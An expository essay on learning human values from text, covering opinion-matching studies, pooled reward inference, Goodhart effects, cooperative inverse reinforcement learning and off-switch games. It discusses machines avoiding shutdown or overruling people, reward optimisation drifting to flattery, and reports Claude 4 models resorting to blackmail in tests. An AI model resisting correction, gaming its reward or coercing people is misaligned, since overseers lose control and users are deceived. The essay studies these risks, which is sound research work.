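Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared language models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 groups in the US population. The models' answers differed from the groups' answers about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch. The models matched some groups especially poorly, including widowed people and those aged 65 and over.

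Other researchers compared models with people in different countries. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) report in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* that Durmus and colleagues found models' answers often resembled opinion in the United States and culturally similar countries. In 2023, Atari and colleagues gave models standard psychological tests, and the results were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

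*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) casts doubt on how much these early comparisons revealed. Using the questions from Santurkar and colleagues and from Durmus and colleagues, it found that every model's answers were closer to uniformly random ones than to those of any American group or any country. A group whose answers were spread evenly across the options would therefore look like a good match for a model, whatever its members believed.

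*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 160 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and work. The prompts described 2,420 groups in 59 countries, each defined by a country and two other facts, such as age and income. The models' average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, where 1 means that a model's spread of answers perfectly matches the group's. They did better for Australia, North America and Europe, and for richer and more technologically advanced countries generally.

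The model with the best average did not perform most evenly across countries, so improving the average doesn't guarantee fairer treatment. When Jian and colleagues asked the questions in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish, accuracy usually rose for countries that speak those languages, but the effect depended on the model. Further training on text in one language helped its speakers unevenly, and training on people's preferences between replies brought no consistent gain. Telling the model how the same group had answered related questions more often improved both accuracy and evenness, but this requires a survey of the group.

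Daryani and colleagues tested four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They had each model estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten of the survey's questions, then placed the estimates on a map that political scientists use to compare cultures. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

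When the prompt named a country, the models' estimates were on average between 0.15 and 0.24 units from that country's latest survey result, compared with between 0.49 and 0.62 when it mentioned only "a population of adults". The models therefore capture much of the difference between countries, but their default estimate for people in general is, on average, further from a country's survey result than the centre of the map is.

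Errors remained even when the country was named. Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, and Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five least accurately placed countries. Most of these have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a model was much more accurate for respondents in the United States and the Czech Republic than for those in Libya, Nigeria or India.

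These studies compare models with people's survey answers. The newer ones used models that developers had trained further after pretraining, so a mismatch may come from the corpus, the later training, or both.

### Many authors treated as one

A program that learns a single reward function from a corpus treats all its authors as one agent, so opposing values can cancel out, as they did for the writers who disagreed about returning lost wallets. If half of the authors choose A over B 95% of the time and the other half do so 5% of the time, the program infers that people are indifferent. Yet with β at 1, each author's rewards for the two options differ by 2.94. If 70% of the authors preferred A, the authors as a whole would choose A 68% of the time, and the program would infer a mild preference for A, with a reward difference of 0.75. No author holds that preference either, and its size depends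 mainly on how many authors are on each side.

Pooling can also rank options wrongly. Suppose a council has an empty plot of land, and residents write to the newspaper proposing a playground, a car park or a garden with a few parking spaces. Half the writers are parents who want the playground most, and the other half are shopkeepers who want the car park most. Each proposes an option with a probability given by noisy rationality:

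| Option | Reward for parents | Reward for shopkeepers | Average reward | Share of letters | Reward inferred from pooled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 37% | 0 |
| Car park | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 37% | 0 |
| Garden with parking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 26% | −0.36 |

The garden has the highest average reward because everyone would be fairly happy with it. It ranks last in the pooled letters because few people write in to propose their second choice.

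More letters would not expose the error if each resident wrote only once. In the first example, authors who were indifferent would also pick A half of the time. Two choices from each author would distinguish the cases, because they would match 90.5% of the time if the authors were divided and 50% of the time if they were indifferent. A program therefore needs to know which texts have the same author. Books and newspaper columns usually have a named author, but many web pages don't.

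### Learning several value systems

Fitting a separate reward function to every author would avoid pooling, but most authors leave too little text for that. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use one reward function for each value, such as speed or low fuel use, that everyone shares. Each person has their own weights on these values, which make up their *value system*. In the paper's example, a driver weights speed at 2 and sustainability at 1. A short route through a congested city scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though it is slower and speed matters more to them.

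The program first learns common reward functions from experts, who compare options by one value at a time, and then infers each person's weights by IRL. It therefore needs only enough evidence from each person to estimate a few weights. But the method assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone means roughly the same thing by each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give fairness as a counterexample to the second assumption, because it can mean either balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Two columnists who both praise fairness may want different things, and one set of common reward functions would hide the difference.

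The tests used only simulated agents. On a map of Shanghai's roads, the program learned to choose the same routes as each simulated driver, but it didn't always recover the driver's weights. One driver gave fuel use a weight of 0 and speed a weight of 0.67, but the program inferred 0.15 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights led to the same routes. Values that usually occur together in text would create the same ambiguity.

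Grouping people requires less evidence from each person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 388 Swiss travellers, who had each made nine choices between two train journeys. The program assigns each traveller to whichever value system best explains their choices, refits each system to its travellers, and repeats. With one value system for everybody, it matched an average of 80.7% of each traveller's choices, compared with 81.5% for two systems and 84.5% for three.

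The three groups were fairly easy to interpret. About 262 travellers mainly wanted comfort, 88 speed and 38 a low price. Business trips made up 23% of the speed group but 9% of the whole sample, although the program had no data on the purpose of the trips. Still, using three systems instead of one brought an improvement of less than four percentage points, and the comfort label is doubtful. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains, and in the 28% of cases where these conflicted, they let the program determine which journey was more comfortable. They suspect that it used this freedom to explain choices made for other reasons.

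The program always used as many groups as it was allowed, so the researchers had to choose the number. More groups fit people better but are harder to tell apart. At the extreme, every person is a group, and there is again little evidence about each. A small minority may not get its own group, in which case the program assigns its members to the nearest larger group.

A machine that acts also needs a policy for each group. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained such policies for simulated societies. In one, firefighters differed in how they weighed professional rules against saving lives by any means. Reward functions learned from a fixed set of comparisons predicted 91.5% of the agents' preferences, but the policies trained on them performed badly. The researchers got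 good policies only when the program could keep asking the agents about its latest behaviour. A corpus is also a fixed set of evidence, and most of its writers can't answer questions.

The other main remedy is to condition on the author, so that a single model predicts what a given kind of person would write or choose. Daryani and colleagues did this by naming a country in the prompt, which cut the models' errors by 0.32 to 0.38 units. Conditioning saves resources because one model covers every group, including groups that nobody defined beforehand. But it requires information about the author, and the model may treat a person as a typical member of their country. An accurate estimate of average opinion in Iran doesn't show what a particular Iranian thinks. Methods that learn a list of numbers for each user can capture more individual differences, but people can't read the numbers to check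 what they represent.

### Choosing weights among groups

Separate value systems are enough when a machine serves one person at a time, but when one decision affects everyone, as with the empty plot, somebody has to decide how much each group counts. Suppose the parents get weight w and the shopkeepers 1 − w. The playground is then worth 3w, the car park 3(1 − w) and the garden 2, so the playground has the highest value if w is above two thirds. A program that set w to the parents' share of the letters would choose the playground if parents wrote 70% of them, even if parents were a minority of residents.

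Researchers can set the weights in other ways, but each involves a moral choice. Weighting people equally favours large countries, and weighting countries equally favours small ones. Daryani and colleagues' averages count India and Uruguay equally, which is reasonable for measuring a model's accuracy but would be an odd way to make global decisions. The rule for combining the groups matters too. With w at 0.7, maximising the weighted total favours the playground, but making the worst-off group as well off as possible favours the garden. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a method that covers the range between these two rules, and its user has to choose a point in that range.

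Any rule that compares the groups' rewards also needs a common scale, which behaviour doesn't supply. If the shopkeepers choose half as consistently as the parents, the same letters imply that the shopkeepers' rewards are twice as large, at 6 for the car park and 4 for the garden. With equal weights, the two options then tie at an average of 3, so the garden loses its lead.

### Values that change over time

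Some of the disagreement in a corpus is between people who lived at different times. Pooling a century of writing about whether married women should have jobs would give an average that might describe neither the first decade nor the last. Ramachandran and Amir's method assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same, but no society's policy stays the same for a century. Dates can separate the periods, as names separate authors, but web pages often give the date a copy was made instead of the date the text was written.

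Language models handle changes in a country's values over time poorly. When Daryani and colleagues named a country but no year in their prompts, the models' answers were closest to surveys older than the latest one. The average gap ranged from 4.5 years for Gemini to 7.0 years for Claude, and adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt hardly reduced it. One possible reason is that people keep writing about a period for decades, so a corpus contains less about recent years than later corpora will, but the study didn't test for causes.

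The researchers also asked the models to estimate values in the years of earlier surveys, going back to about 1999. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the movement. In four countries that had barely changed, all the models estimated more change than the surveys had recorded. Six countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, had reversed direction. The four models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases (six countries for each model), counting only sharp turns of at least half the real size. Most countries had moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period, and a model that had learned this general trend and applied it everywhere would make similar errors.

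Better estimates of how values change would not show which changes were improvements. A program could give more weight to the most recent text, because people have learned from experience. It would then count any recent change as an improvement, and a program built this way in 1850 would have had no basis for predicting that its values would improve. A program could instead extend the trend and adopt the values people seem to be moving towards, but trends can reverse. Daryani and colleagues cite research showing that several former Soviet states moved back towards traditional values and concern with security after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. A program that had extended the earlier trend would have been wrong about what people there came to want, and one that followed the reversal would have treated the effects of poverty as moral progress.

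People who changed their minds provide better evidence, because they have held both views and often explain why they gave one up. A program could collect their accounts and check whether more people moved in one direction than the other, and whether they moved after learning new facts or after losing their jobs. It would still need a standard for which reasons for changing one's mind are good, and writers who moved in opposite directions disagree about that too.

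## Using inferred values to direct an AI system

Even if a program overcame these difficulties and produced a reward function that described the values of a group of people about as well as text allows, its designers would still have to decide how to use it. They could build a machine that maximises it, or one that treats it as a first guess and keeps learning from the people it serves. They could also do without a separate reward function and rely on what a language model has already learned about values in pretraining.

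### Maximising the inferred reward

A reward function can look accurate on ordinary examples and still mislead a machine that maximises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible outputs. Suppose they are replies to someone who has found a wallet: sound advice, vague advice, and a rare reply that mostly flatters the reader. The inferred reward gives 60% of its weight to how acceptable a reply is and 40% to an irrelevant quality, such as how pleasant it sounds.

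| Reply | Share before training | Acceptability | Irrelevant quality | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Vague advice | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flattery | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A machine that maximised the inferred reward would always flatter, because flattery has the highest reward. The reward still seems to work on a sample of ordinary replies, because it ranks sound advice above vague advice and flattery is rare in the sample.

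Optimising less strongly for the inferred reward gives better results. Training that penalises a chatbot for departing from its starting policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(β × inferred reward) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A larger β means a weaker penalty, and so stronger optimisation.

| β | Sound advice | Vague advice | Flattery | Average inferred reward | Average acceptability |
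|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.639 | 0.43 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague advice with sound advice, which the inferred reward correctly scores higher. Once the vague advice is gone, only sound advice and flattery remain, and the reward wrongly scores flattery higher, by just 0.02. The average inferred reward rises in every row, so a designer who watched only that number would see no problem.

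This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. PARED's frozen classifiers failed in the same way when the model's replies grew longer and longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures to strong optimisation, which pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to learn the reward, where nothing has corrected the reward's errors. A reward inferred from a corpus would be least reliable for actions that nobody has written about, and a very capable machine would find many such actions.

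The damage depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose the inferred reward is the true reward plus an error, and a machine searches millions of options for the highest inferred reward. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the search remains useful if extreme true rewards are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, a very high inferred reward is probably due to error, and further searching becomes useless or harmful. Designers can't easily check which case they are in, because a sample of ordinary options contains few extreme errors.

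Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In 2023, Gao and colleagues had found that true reward first rises as a model moves away from its starting point and later stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues model the choice of a reply as picking from many candidates whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, and prove that

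gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards and K is the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. For example, picking the best of 16 replies gives a K of at most log 16, or about 2.8. M is the number of comparisons between replies in the training data, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M replies and contain no information about the others, so a policy can at most find the best relevant reply among those 2M. The best of N random draws improves only with the square root of log N.

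Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM). A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward's errors. When data are the constraint, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, so someone with 1,000 would need a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a large reward model stood in for human judges, curves of this shape explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. The theory assumes that comparing two replies gives no information about a third, which isn't true of real reward models, so the close fit is better evidence for the formula than its derivation is.

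In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, designers of an extremely capable AI system can avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from the system's competence. A robot that follows a random policy falls over and does no harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world beyond recognition. A library contains a huge amount of information, but only the information about values that ends up in the reward function counts towards the amount required.

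Their result applies to machines that pursue a fixed reward function defined only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues conclude that designers who use such a reward function must limit the machine's capabilities, and that with the right limit the machine produces valuable results, much as in the row for β = 30 above. Designers could instead give up the fixed reward function.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

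*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both act in the same environment and receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the person act.

The game gives the person a reason to teach the robot what they value. In one example, the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person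 instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can be the wrong way to act when a robot is learning. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences, a demonstrator who chose informative routes gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards than one who collected the most reward, and the robot then performed better under the true rewards. The reward-maximizing demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

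The people whose writing makes up a corpus were not playing this game. Someone who wrote to a newspaper in 1900 had no reason to choose words that would help a machine. Even fables are meant to teach children who already share most of the storyteller's assumptions. Text can therefore supply the robot's prior, as Russell proposes, but a machine that only reads does not get the benefit of a teacher.

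### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask

If a machine can't learn anything more about the reward, its uncertainty doesn't affect its behaviour, because it does best to maximise the average of the possible reward functions. Uncertainty matters when someone can provide more information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off.

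Suppose a household machine is considering throwing out a box of old letters. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to their owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner always decides correctly, asking her is worth 7 on average, because she approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. So the machine has a reason to ask even though its only aim is to serve her.

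If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 10 × (0.7 − e), which is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. When a right action gains as much as a wrong one loses, the machine asks as long as she is less likely to be mistaken than it is. A machine that was 99% sure would ask only if she erred less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this right in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the same calculation would lead a wrongly confident machine to overrule an adult.

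A machine's confidence in the values it infers therefore matters as much as their accuracy. A program that treated a million newspaper reports as a million independent observations would become almost certain of a reward function distorted by reporting bias. Methods that return a single best reward function, such as GRACE, give no measure of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

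Making a machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because one that knew nothing about its owner's wishes would have to ask about everything and would be little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty reduced the robot's performance more when it had more actions to choose from. The result for perfectly rational people also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, when either side has private information, a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if the person is rational and both want the same things. For instance, if the machine knows that the letters are photocopies and the owner doesn't, it learns less from her refusal about what she wants.

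### When the machine's belief is wrong

An off switch is meant for emergencies, including mistakes in the machine's design. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot's uncertainty about human values may not protect people from such mistakes. In the paper's game, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot calculates the plan's value as 2 + 52θ. Since this is either 2 or 54, the plan always appears better than the safe option or shutting down, and nothing the person says can change the robot's choice. The robot loses 50 in 5% of games, which is enough to make the average result negative whatever the person does.

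If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can earn 0.9 on average. But this protection fails in another version of the game, where the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works. In IRL from text, a system could infer a reward function with its sign reversed if it reads sarcasm literally. The same error could arise because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, opposite reward functions can fit behaviour equally well.

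Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argues that even a machine without such errors will eventually stop deferring. Once it has learned everything it can about people's preferences, it will maximise its best estimate as if it were a fixed goal. Rohin Shah, in a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, replies that this is harmful only if the final estimate is wrong, because a correct estimate would include people's wish not to be killed. Russell answers that a machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero, and should add more complex hypotheses when simple ones explain people badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation.

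Partial identifiability is another problem for Russell's answer. A system that gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero will settle on it only if some evidence favours it, and text can fit two opposite reward functions equally well.

Cooperative IRL is also hard to compute because the robot has to plan while considering every reward function it thinks possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes exact planning as still intractable for a robot that has to respond in real time. But approximations have improved. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a program to help people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player could see the house plan, and there were more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. One part of the program predicts the plan and the player's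 next moves, and another searches for helpful actions.

Working with a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones elsewhere.

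The choice of behavioural model also affected the quality of the assistants. A simulated player trained to be noisily rational finished 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and it predicted people's moves badly. Simulated players that combined imitation of real people with planning came much closer to human behaviour and produced the best assistants.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would know the task, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user. In Minecraft, each block can be checked against the plan of the house, but for a task such as advising someone about a family quarrel, the reward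 would depend on the judge's own idea of good advice.

### What a pretrained model already knows

A language model trained on most of what people have published may need only a little further training to act on human values. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, puts the chance of this at about 10%. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything about its trees, but the trees would be hard to find in it. Neural networks trained only to predict, by contrast, develop simple internal signals for trees, sometimes a single artificial neuron. Wentworth argues that this happens because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. He gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

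Training would then have to make the system use its existing representation of human values. Any data about what people want are only a proxy for their values, and a system that learned the proxy exactly would flatter people where the data rewarded flattery. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to make the representation useful, but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced them. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance if the representation exists. He worries most that the system will learn to look right to its designers.

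*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), written after GPT-4 appeared, argued that *value identification* was easier than researchers at MIRI had expected. Value identification means producing a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. Barnett distinguished this from understanding values, since a machine might understand them but lie about them or keep silent. GPT-4 gave sensible answers about right and wrong when asked, and Barnett expected later models to serve as an adequate value function, about as reliable as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that making a machine care would be easy.

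Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Barnett's post that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements accurately. He thinks the hard part is getting values into a machine's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes this step harder. Barnett answered that he had never claimed MIRI believed otherwise. Part of their dispute was about what MIRI had said years earlier, but other comments discussed whether a model's knowledge of values makes the remaining problem smaller.

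One commenter compared consulting GPT-4 with telephoning a stranger to ask what is good, which is also easy to arrange but which nobody thinks solves the problem. Another replied that a stranger is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge. A third pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. The important question is whether human values become easier for training to select than the alternatives, and better prediction doesn't guarantee that. In favour of optimism, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that AI systems now understand concepts such as honesty early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the systems' motivations.

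Vojta Kovařík, also in the discussion of Barnett's post, accepts that current models care about people's preferences to some extent. He says the hard part is making powerful systems care about them robustly, which includes generalising correctly and not breaking down under much stronger optimisation. That objection also applies to Barnett's value function. A model's answers may match people's judgements on ordinary cases, but a machine that searched for the outcome the model rated highest would tend to find outcomes the model had wrongly rated highly.

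Recent experiments partly support both sides. Claude Sonnet 4 was better than most Americans at predicting everyday norms, yet Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and Li and colleagues' models sometimes misused a safety rule to justify harm. Knowledge of values is therefore not enough to produce good conduct. But training on texts that explained or illustrated the values behind good conduct made both harmful behaviours much rarer. Such brief training probably works partly because the model already understands the ideas in it, which is roughly what Wentworth hoped. These tests used invented situations, and none involved anything like the optimisation that worries Kovařík.

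### What people value and what a machine ought to do

All these uses assume that a machine should act on what people value. Text can show that most writers condemn theft, but to conclude that a machine ought not to steal, a designer needs a further premise, such as that machines ought to do what most writers approve of. More text can't supply that premise, because a sentence recommending that machines follow the majority only shows what its writer thinks. This is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that it affects cooperative IRL too, through the machine's prior over reward functions.

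Russell supplies the premise with his principle that a machine's only objective should be to realise what people want. The is–ought objection doesn't refute this principle, but it shows that the principle is a moral position adopted by the machine's designers. The principle is attractive because the machine doesn't have to solve ethics. However, some preferences are cruel, and Dale and Saad point to sadists and sociopaths in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* as a reason not to align machines with whatever people happen to prefer. They also argue that the origins of human values are a reason to doubt that AI should adopt them unchanged. For example, evolution may have led people to favour their own group because this helped their ancestors survive, whether or not it was right.

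Anyone who corrects these values has to judge them by other values with the same history. Correction is still possible because people often use one value to criticise another, as when they argue that loyalty to one's group can be unfair. Text contains many such arguments, so a program could learn how people criticise values as well as which values they hold. Its designers would still have to decide which criticisms it should accept.

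They also have to choose which human attitudes the machine should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. If a smoker asks a household machine for cigarettes, each target could lead to a different action:

| Target | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Buy any cigarettes |
| Intentions | Buy the smoker's usual brand |
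| Revealed preferences | Order the brand every week unprompted |
| Ideal preferences | Help the smoker quit, if a well-informed smoker would want that |
| Interests | Weigh the smoker's health against the pleasure of smoking |
| Values | Also consider the children who live in the house |

A corpus contains evidence about all six, but the evidence can't show which one the machine should follow.

The other objection in *The Specification Trap* is that people may not have a single reward function for a machine to find. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to become a lawyer or a musician, even after the lawyer's salary rises slightly. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value to her, the extra money should have led her to choose law. Finding a reward function that fits her behaviour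 doesn't answer the objection, because Cao and colleagues' formula produces one for any policy that gives every action some chance.

A broad prior over reward functions expresses uncertainty about which one a person has, but still assumes that she has one. In cooperative IRL, the machine asks her questions because her answers are evidence about fixed reward parameters that she already knows. If there are no such parameters, her answer is a decision she makes when asked, and the machine should ask because the decision is hers to make.
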